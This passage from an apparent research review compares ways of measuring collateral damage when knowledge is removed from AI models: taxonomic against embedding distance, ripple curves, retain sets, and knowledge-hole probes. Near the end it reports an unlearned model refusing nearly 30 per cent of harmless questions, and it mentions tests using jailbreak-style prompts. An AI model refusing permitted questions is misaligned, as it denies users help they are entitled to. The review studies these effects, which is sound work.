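The artificial data had a perfect hierarchy, and the autoencoder still failed to recover it. Absorption is therefore a fault of the autoencoder, not evidence that the model lacks a hierarchy. It could still cause leakage. If a developer suppresses an "animal" feature that doesn't activate on dogs because narrower features do, the model may keep writing about dogs. This is an inference from how absorption works, as Chanin and colleagues didn't test suppression.

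Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, examined the problem in autoencoders trained on images. They set out seven requirements for a useful hierarchy. For instance, a parent should be more general than its children, siblings should resemble one another, and an active child should imply an active parent. For a child c and a parent p, they measure the last requirement as

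$$P(p \text{ active} \mid c \text{ active})$$

A score of 1 means that the broad feature is always on when the narrow one is. The broad feature could still weaken as the narrow one gets stronger, which would be a softer form of absorption, so the researchers also measure whether the two activations rise together.

They find that the features generally provide a basis for sensible hierarchies, but that both forms of absorption systematically damage them. They also define a hierarchy more loosely than a taxonomy does. They count "tennis racket" as a child of "tennis", although a racket is equipment, not a kind of sport. An autoencoder could meet all seven requirements and still organise its features by theme, so a good score wouldn't show that WordNet distances match closeness inside the model.

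### WordNet families against random groups

In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) examine more directly whether an autoencoder's features follow WordNet. They begin with a theory of when an autoencoder should represent a whole family, such as apple, banana and pear, by its parent, "fruit". They call this absorption too, although here the parent replaces the children.

Suppose k children are active at once. Each consists of the shared parent direction plus a part of its own with length α, and the autoencoder pays a penalty λ for every active feature. Representing each child separately costs kλ and leaves no error. Representing only the parent costs λ and leaves an error of α²k. The two options cost the same when

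$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

Above this threshold, representing the parent alone is more efficient. With α = 1, the threshold falls from 2 for two active children to 1.33 for four, so having more active children favours representing the parent alone. On artificial data, the predicted threshold was within 15 per cent of the observed one in all 30 settings.

For a real model, they used Pythia-160m, a language model with 160 million parameters. For each WordNet family, they measured how much better the autoencoder's features matched the parent than the children on average. They then correlated this gap with the order the theory predicts, controlling for family size. A negative correlation supports the theory.

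| Layer | Families used to choose the measure | New families | Number of new families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.681 | −0.605 | 75 |
| 11 | −0.933 | −0.914 | 41 |

The team fixed the measure before testing the new families, which makes those results more convincing. They also replaced each family's real children with words from other families 500 times. The random groups never matched the true families' result in either layer, so p = 0.002, the lowest value possible with 500 draws. WordNet's families therefore correspond to real structure in the autoencoder's features.

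However, the correlation was weaker at layer 9 and absent at layer 3. The two successful layers, 6 and 11, also needed different ways of calculating a family's direction. The method that worked at layer 6 did not do significantly better than random groups at layer 11 (p = 0.108). The random groups were not matched to the true families on every other property, such as how common the words were. The team had originally planned to score individual prompts, but replaced that test when family size turned out to dominate the scores.

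In a further experiment, adding a family's parent direction to the model's activations made the model more likely to name the parent category, and reversing the direction had the opposite effect. But adding a child's direction produced the same median shift as adding the parent's. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the effect belongs to the family as a whole. For measuring damage, this supports treating a family as one nearby group. It doesn't support using exact positions in the taxonomy, because that assumes a parent and a child affect the model in separate ways.

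### Ranking ten neighbours

All of this evidence is indirect, because it concerns how models arrange concepts and not the effects of removing one. In *Automating Evaluation of Diffusion Model Unlearning with (Vision-) Language Model World Knowledge*, Yeats, Hannan and colleagues (2025) tested the link between closeness and damage in Stable Diffusion 1.4, but they ranked neighbours with a language model instead of a taxonomy.

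The team prompted the language model for concepts near the target in three rounds, then merged and shuffled the suggestions. They had the model sort the list by relevance to the target three times, averaged the positions and kept the top ten. After removing the target from the image generator with ESD or Receler, they generated 30 pictures of each neighbour with the original and the modified generator. They measured the damage by kernel inception distance, which rises as two sets of pictures become less alike.

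The table gives the rank correlation between a neighbour's position in the list and its damage. A negative value means that neighbours closer to the target tended to change more. Each column heading gives the size, in billions of parameters, of the Llama model that ranked the neighbours.

| Erased concept | Method | 8 | 70 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula 1 car | ESD | −0.126 | −0.570 | −0.672 |
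| Formula 1 car | Receler | −0.356 | −0.637 | −0.636 |
| Van Gogh style | Receler | −0.664 | −0.753 | −0.717 |

All nine correlations have the expected sign. But with only ten concepts, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and only four do. The nine correlations are also not independent, because they come from just three edited generators.

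Yeats and colleagues suggest that more capable language models rank concepts in a way that better predicts damage. The two larger models did get stronger correlations than the smallest one in every row. But each model also chose its own ten concepts, so the smallest model's weaker correlations could come from a poor list as easily as from a poor ranking. Its list for the racing car included both "Indycar" and "Indy car", as well as "open-wheeler" and "open-wheel racing car", which mean nearly the same thing.

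The lists also mix damage with successful removal. Two of the three lists for Van Gogh's style put his own painting *The Starry Night* first, and a generator that has lost his style should produce something different for that prompt. This problem doesn't explain the whole result, because the 70-billion-parameter model's list contained none of his paintings and still gave the strongest correlation in the study.

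The correlations are broadly similar to those that Ahmed and colleagues found for image similarity and Su and colleagues found for text embeddings, so each of these measures predicts damage moderately well. The Formula 1 lists are a harder test than an ordinary ripple curve because nearly every entry is a racing vehicle. A taxonomy would probably place most of them at the same distance and so could not rank them.

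No study discussed here has correlated damage with the number of WordNet links. The case for using the taxonomy to measure distance therefore depends on combining Nava and Wyart's evidence about structure with separate evidence that overlap leads to damage.

### Taxonomy or text similarity?

A taxonomy has practical advantages as a measure of distance between concepts. Experts fix the links before anyone trains or edits the model, so the distances can't change to suit a result. A critic can check every step between two concepts and object to a particular link. The tree also distinguishes a concept's subclasses from its siblings. These advantages are inferences from the design of taxonomies, as none of the studies compared taxonomic distance with closeness inside a model on these points.

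The main weakness of taxonomic distance is that it can miss associations by topic or use. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* that removing nudity from an image generator can also suppress the concept of a person. Nudity is a state and a person is a living thing, so a taxonomy based on "is a" links would presumably place them far apart, even though they appear together in pictures. A ripple curve drawn from the taxonomy would show this damage as an isolated failure far from the removed concept.

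Text similarity should catch more cases of this kind because it reflects the contexts in which people use words. RippleBench's search, for example, placed a disease near a virus that can cause it. But the search also confused different senses of the same word, which a taxonomy with separate senses avoids. Human raters confirmed that the topics it ranked as near were closer than those it ranked as far, but they did not confirm its order among distant topics.

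Measured distance also depends on the model used to measure it. In Yeats and colleagues' test with ESD, replacing the smallest ranking model with the largest changed the correlation from −0.126 to −0.672, although the edited generator was the same. Embedding distances probably have a similar problem because they reflect gaps and biases in the encoder's training text, but this is an inference, and the size of the effect is unknown. The risk seems greatest when the distance measure and the tested model share a component, as CLIP-based distances and Stable Diffusion do. If CLIP represents a concept badly, its measured distance could be wrong and the concept could also be unusually easy to damage.

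A taxonomy avoids that circularity because it is independent of the model, but this also means it can't reveal overlap between two concepts that comes only from a quirk in one model's training data. Wang and colleagues, for example, estimated much more overlap between "castle" and its neighbours in one image generator than in another, although the WordNet distances were the same for both.

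## Should removal of hazardous knowledge be judged by a curve or a retain set?

Developers who remove hazardous knowledge usually report two scores, one for the hazard and one for everything else. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, plot their filtered models' general knowledge against their scores on proxy questions about biological threats. A ripple curve replaces the general score with many scores, arranged by an imperfect measure of distance from the hazard. The extra detail has to be worth the work of producing and interpreting it.

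### What an average hides

The 2024 paper that introduced WMDP contains a clear case of damage hidden by an average. When Li and colleagues used CUT to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B, accuracy on MMLU fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 per cent. When they plotted some subjects separately, accuracy had held up in college biology and college computer science but dropped sharply in virology and computer security, where the model had lost even introductory material. These are only two of MMLU's 57 subjects, so the losses had little effect on the average.

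Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) searched systematically for such losses in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*. They define a knowledge hole as a sensible question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, even though the forget set doesn't contain the answer. The last condition excludes intended forgetting.

To test for gaps in knowledge near the target, a language model picked keywords from the forget set and wrote harmless questions about them. For biology, 200 passages yielded 1,000 questions. A filter then removed invalid questions and any that could be answered from the forget set, which left 105. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant an incomplete or meaningless answer.

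The biology test used a published RMU version of Zephyr-7B. For the other three methods in the table, Ko and colleagues trained Mistral-7B to forget 50 harmful answers on subjects such as drugs and weapons, then tested it on 161 nearby questions. LLMU and GAKL build on gradient ascent, while NPOGD combines NPO with ordinary training on retained text. The middle three columns show scores before and after unlearning.

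| Method | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench (1–10) | Nearby questions (1–10) | Nearby answers graded 1, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 58.5 → 57.4 | 7.3 → 7.0 | 7.8 → 4.5 | 45.7 |
| NPOGD | 53.5 → 53.6 | 6.7 → 6.0 | 7.3 → 3.7 | 31.7 |
| LLMU | 53.5 → 51.2 | 6.7 → 5.1 | 7.3 → 3.5 | 38.5 |
| GAKL | 53.5 → 51.6 | 6.7 → 5.5 | 7.3 → 2.3 | 75.2 |

The RMU model lost about one point on MMLU but gave the worst possible answer to 48 of the 105 nearby questions. The original model gave no answers that bad. The RMU model couldn't coherently answer a question about how virology relates to molecular biology, medicine and biochemistry.

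Question format can't explain the RMU result. A defender of the retain set could object that MMLU is multiple-choice while the nearby questions need a written answer, which is harder for a damaged model. But MT-Bench also grades written answers, and the RMU model's score there fell by only 4 per cent, compared with 43 per cent on the nearby questions. The objection is stronger for the other three methods, whose MT-Bench scores fell by 10 to 24 per cent, but those drops mean that an ordinary test had already shown some of the damage.

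The scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, are stronger evidence against relying on a retain set. All three methods used on Mistral involved training the model on this test as retain data, and all three resulting models scored higher on it than the original. A developer relying on that score would have concluded that unlearning had improved the model.

These results are less informative about semantic distance because Ko and colleagues chose nearby questions by keyword. By their definition, a cooking question would count as nearby if it shared the word "mix" with a dangerous recipe. The low scores could come from shared words as well as related subjects, as some of the damage in the SUITE tests did. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in models that handle both pictures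 and text. It uses harmless tasks built around patterns found in harmful answers, such as giving step-by-step solutions. After RMU, the response quality of LLaVA-1.5-7B on these tasks fell by more than 79 per cent, while its losses on standard tests were modest. The tasks resembled the target in form rather than subject, so a curve based on a taxonomy would probably have missed the damage too.

### Searching for failures

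Ko and colleagues report an even higher failure rate in a second test. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate model to write sensible questions that the unlearned model would answer with nonsense. They then kept only the most successful questions and removed near-duplicates. The RMU model gave the worst possible answer to 98.7 per cent of the 75 remaining questions, while the original model answered them well, with an average grade of 7.7. Because the team selected questions that made the RMU model fail, this figure does not measure how often ordinary users would meet a failure, but it shows that many such questions exist.

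The team intended this search to reach knowledge unrelated to the target, but with RMU it mostly found questions similar in meaning to the first set. The result is therefore weak evidence that RMU damages unrelated knowledge.

They also tried training the unlearned LLMU model on the questions it had failed. This improved its answers but brought back some of the harmful ones. They then added failed questions to the retain data and repeated the unlearning from the start. This avoided the harmful answers, but the average grade on nearby questions rose and fell over three rounds, from 3.5 to 6.1, then 2.4, then 4.7. After each round, the search found new questions that the model answered with nonsense.

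Ko and colleagues conclude that evaluators should write new questions for each unlearned model. This is an argument against any fixed test, including a curve built from a fixed list of questions. However, evaluators can't compare the scores of models tested on different questions.

### Who needs the nearest knowledge

An average also doesn't reflect who uses the lost knowledge. The harmless subjects closest to a dangerous virus include vaccines, immunology and diagnosis, which doctors and public health researchers need. For them, many wrong answers in these subjects are much worse than the same number spread across history, law and geography.

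When Li and colleagues designed WMDP, they mainly included knowledge useful for attacks, because removing defensive knowledge, such as biosafety protocols, could prevent good uses of a model. They wrote chemistry questions to measure hazards but did not unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* similarly warns that removing all high-school chemistry to prevent misuse would probably go too far.

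Damage to knowledge near the target can also make a model less safe. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model without a detailed understanding of security flaws may fail to recognise and avoid similar flaws in new situations.

Li and colleagues suggest giving the public the unlearned model and giving approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, the original. Damage to nearby knowledge would then matter less, because the people most affected would use the original. But this works only while the developer controls access, not once the weights are public. It also leaves out students, nurses and others who have good reasons to ask about infections but are unlikely to get approval. The developer would still need to know what the public version had lost before deciding who needs the original.

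### The case for a single retain set

A standard retain set such as MMLU takes less work to use than a curve because it already exists. Building *RippleBench* required choosing a measure of distance, collecting neighbours, and writing and checking hundreds of thousands of questions.

A retain set also makes results from different teams easy to compare. Li and colleagues, Ko and colleagues, and Gandikota and colleagues all report that the original Zephyr-7B scores 58.5 per cent on MMLU, and their unlearned versions score 57.0, 57.4 and 56.6 per cent. Tests of nearby knowledge have no such common scale. Diamant and colleagues and Ko and colleagues both tested published RMU versions of Zephyr and found heavy damage near the target. But one team measured accuracy and the other graded written answers, so we can't tell whether they agree on the amount of damage.

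A single score can also give a clear result. Maiwald and colleagues filtered viruses out of protein models' training data and tested whether the error on non-viral proteins changed by no more than 0.02 nats. The change was within that limit by a wide statistical margin. Readers could object to the choice of 0.02, but they can still check the result against it.

People can't judge removal by a curve unless they agree on what a good one looks like, and *RippleBench* explicitly declines to prescribe a shape. Its broad aim is for losses to be large near the target and small far away, but it leaves open how quickly they should shrink in between. It adds that a flat curve may mean too much damage in one setting and acceptable suppression in another. If one method does more damage near the target and another does more far from it, their curves cross, and the curves alone can't settle which method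 is better.

Researchers can also influence the result through their choice of distance measure. *RippleBench* found a much smaller gap between the target and its neighbours when it measured distance by cosine similarity instead of search rank. A developer who chooses the measure after seeing the results could pick the more flattering one. A public map of which knowledge survived near a hazard could also be misused.

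Defenders of graded tests can answer the objection that distance depends on judgement, because choosing a retain set also requires judging what is near the target. Researchers have disagreed about whether virology belongs to the target, for example, and the final average doesn't show where they drew the boundary. The objections about cost, comparability and the lack of a clear verdict are harder to answer.

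### Splitting the retain set in two

A compromise is to keep the ordinary retain set but report its closest subjects separately. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) did this for 12 unlearning methods in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*. They targeted WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions and split MMLU into a near part (virology, college biology and computer security) and a far part (all other subjects).

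They also measured changes inside the model. For each weight θᵢ, they estimated how sensitive the model's error L is to that weight on a collection of texts C:

$$F_i(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\left(\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

Doing this for many weights gives a list of sensitivities. The internal change is the size of the difference between the lists before and after unlearning, as a percentage of the original list's size. A large change means the weights now affect the model's predictions on such texts differently, but it doesn't prove any knowledge is gone.

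The table shows results for six of the methods on Llama-3.1-8B. The accuracy columns give the percentage of the original score that the model lost. Adaptive-RMU is a variant of RMU, and DPO trains a model to prefer one answer over another. LoKU+FILA and Obliviate are also unlearning methods.

| Method | Accuracy lost, target | Accuracy lost, near subjects | Internal change, target | Internal change, near | Internal change, general text |
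|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 48.4 | 27.9 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| Adaptive-RMU | 53.9 | 49.2 | 6.4 | 6.6 | 0.5 |
| NPO | 29.4 | 16.4 | 6.1 | 12.2 | 1.9 |
| DPO | 9.3 | 6.6 | 7.6 | 17.8 | 0.2 |
| LoKU+FILA | 58.9 | 59.0 | 14.2 | 14.4 | 12.2 |
| Obliviate | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The near score separates RMU from Adaptive-RMU, which removed slightly more of the target knowledge but did much more damage to the near subjects. RMU's losses are larger than they appear, because a model that only guesses still gets a quarter of the answers right. Two of the methods that wrecked the model lowered its scores by 55.1 per cent on the target and 59.0 per cent on the near subjects, which must be close to the most a model can lose. Compared with those losses, RMU removed almost nine tenths of the target knowledge that the questions can detect, and nearly half of the near knowledge.

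Some researchers reduce the near and far scores to one number. Wang and colleagues subtract the percentage of neighbouring concepts that an image generator keeps from the percentage of unrelated concepts it keeps. The averages in their main test give a gap of 11 points for UCE and 53 for STEREO. A large gap shows that damage is concentrated near the target, but a gap of zero can mean either that the generator kept everything or that it lost both kinds of concept equally. The difference between target and near losses in the table has the same problem. It is 0.6 for Obliviate, which hardly changed the model, and −0.1 for LoKU+FILA, which ruined it. Both of the scores behind a difference therefore need to be reported.

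The near score is also an average, so it can hide damage just as the larger one does. Li and colleagues found that unlearning preserved college biology but badly damaged virology and computer security, yet Ataee and Triantafillou put all three in the same group. If the three subjects had equal weight and equal starting scores, RMU's 27.9 per cent loss could come from a similar loss in each, or from a loss of about 42 per cent in two and none in the third.

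Still, a split into near and far topics probably captures most of what a curve can currently show. Human raters confirmed only that broad division in *RippleBench*. In tests by Peleg and colleagues and by Su and colleagues, the average loss of accuracy shrank at the first step away from the target but shrank little after that. A longer curve is most useful for finding where damage stops, but existing distance measures aren't yet accurate enough to do that reliably.

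The internal measurements are harder to use. DPO changed the model's internal response to near text more than twice as much as its response to target text, yet accuracy on the near subjects fell by only 6.6 per cent. Across all 12 methods, the internal gap between target and near text was almost uncorrelated with the gap in accuracy (r = −0.13). Ataee and Triantafillou suggest that the accuracy test may have missed hidden damage, or that the internal changes may have had no immediate effect on behaviour. They cannot independently tell which is right, because nobody knows where in the weights a piece of knowledge is stored. For now, internal change can justify further testing, but it cannot replace a near score.

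Two groups have already reported results at more than one level. Maiwald and colleagues, who include staff of the UK AI Security Institute, reported the effect of their filters separately for several groups of viruses. They also found that, as models grew, those trained without viruses improved at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins only 36 per cent as much as unfiltered models did, compared with 99 per cent for other proteins. The losses among viruses were very uneven. In the largest model, the average correlation with laboratory results fell by 0.34 for retroviruses but by less than 0.02 for two other families. Most of this detail concerns the target, however, and the non-viral proteins still have a single average. At Anthropic, Chen and colleagues split the retain side instead, scoring biology and chemistry separately from other subjects.

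### When the hazard depends on the use

Both a curve and a retain set sort questions by subject, but many subjects are dangerous only in some uses. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) addresses this problem with a benchmark of 2,583 pairs of harmful and harmless examples. The pairs cover 68 concepts, such as encryption, automation and social engineering (manipulating people into giving away information or access). The examples in a pair share a concept, so the semantic distance between them is zero and a curve would place both at the same point.

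The harmful examples came from an existing collection of unsafe model answers, and GPT-5 wrote a harmless counterpart for each. A model was first trained on both kinds, and then an attempt was made to unlearn the harmful ones. A language model scored the resulting answers from 0 to 1, rating answers to harmful questions for harm and answers to harmless questions for helpfulness. The main measure, contextual separation, is the helpfulness score minus the harm score.

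The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Model | Harm | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Trained on both kinds of example | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Then gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Then SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Then UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Trained on harmless examples and refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
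| Trained on harmless examples only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Among the unlearning methods, RMU separated the two uses best, but it scored only half as high as a model that had never seen the harmful examples. It also left the model more harmful than the original. Gradient ascent removed most of the helpful answers along with the harmful ones.

Which concepts separated well depended more on the model than on the method. Automation was among the three worst concepts for all four methods on Llama, but among the three best for three of the methods on a small Qwen model. A concept's result in one model is therefore a poor guide to its result in another.

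The test has several limitations. The harmful answers come from GPT-3.5 and the harmless ones from GPT-5, so a model could learn to distinguish them partly by style. The test questions come from the training examples, which favours the two reference models in the last rows. The original Llama's helpfulness score of 0.26 is surprisingly low for a chat model answering harmless questions. The score may partly reward resemblance to the training answers, which the original model had not seen.

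Kale and Harris deliberately excluded inherently malicious concepts, such as explicit bioterrorism, and concepts where even asking for information may indicate a harmful aim. *ConceptGuard* therefore covers moderate harms such as fraud and disinformation, which is its most important limit when applied to hazardous knowledge. Its case against sorting by subject is strong for encryption, which has many ordinary uses, but weaker for detailed knowledge of weapons, where the subject is already a good sign of the hazard.

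### Dangerous abilities from harmless knowledge

Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, such as particular facts, from capabilities, which arise when a model combines many pieces of knowledge, often from different fields. After losing the facts that look dangerous, a model may still be able to combine harmless ones into the same dangerous capability. Removing the harmless ones as well would destroy many useful abilities.

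If this is right, a good result on either kind of test is ambiguous. A model that scores low on the forget set can't answer those questions, but it may still be able to work out the answers another way. A high score on nearby knowledge is good for legitimate users, but it may also mean the model has kept what it needs to rebuild the capability. Barez and colleagues therefore want evaluators to check directly whether a model can reconstruct what it was supposed to lose.

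Li and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a working plan. The two groups disagree mainly about how well models can reason from the knowledge left after unlearning. Barez and colleagues ran no experiment to measure how often models can rebuild what was removed. Their argument becomes more serious as models get better at reasoning, and most of the unlearning experiments used models with only a few billion parameters.

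### When spread is welcome

If dangerous abilities depend on neighbouring knowledge, developers may want unlearning to affect that knowledge too. WMDP partly relies on this spread, because its published questions are only proxies for the most hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues tested these proxies against 122 biology questions that they had judged too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on both sets, before and after unlearning, so the unlearning had also affected the more dangerous material. A test that counted all loss outside the published questions as damage would have treated this result as a failure.

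In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that unlearning spread usefully over a much greater distance. They made two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, unlearn the answers to 100 harmful requests, then tested 100 different harmful requests using prompts designed to get around the models' safety training. The share that produced harmful answers fell from more than 70 per cent to less than 10, although some kinds of prompt still worked more often. As the title suggests, unlearning how to steal could also weaken a model's ability to explain how to make a bomb, though a taxonomy of subjects would probably place the two far apart.

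Zhang and colleagues found that the models' internal representations of harmful answers clustered separately from those of harmless answers. Harmful answers to different requests also shared steps and phrases, so making some of them unlikely affected the others.

The models kept most related harmless knowledge. The team wrote 100 harmless questions close to the unlearned material, such as how a city's water supply works. After Safe Unlearning, the team's main unlearning method, the two models still gave detailed and useful answers to 97 and 99 per cent of them. The Llama model's MMLU accuracy fell only from 67.8 to 67.4 per cent.

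After unlearning, the same Llama model refused 29.6 per cent of 250 harmless questions that other researchers had written to look dangerous, up from 4.0 per cent before. Much of this increase was avoidable, because another method, Circuit Breaker, blocked most harmful answers about as well but raised the refusal rate only to 5.2 per cent.

These results make it hard to grade a loss near a hazard by distance alone. A model that stops answering a question about poisons may have become safer or less useful, depending on what the question asked. Evaluators have to decide which questions the model should still answer before they can count the loss as damage in a curve or a near score.
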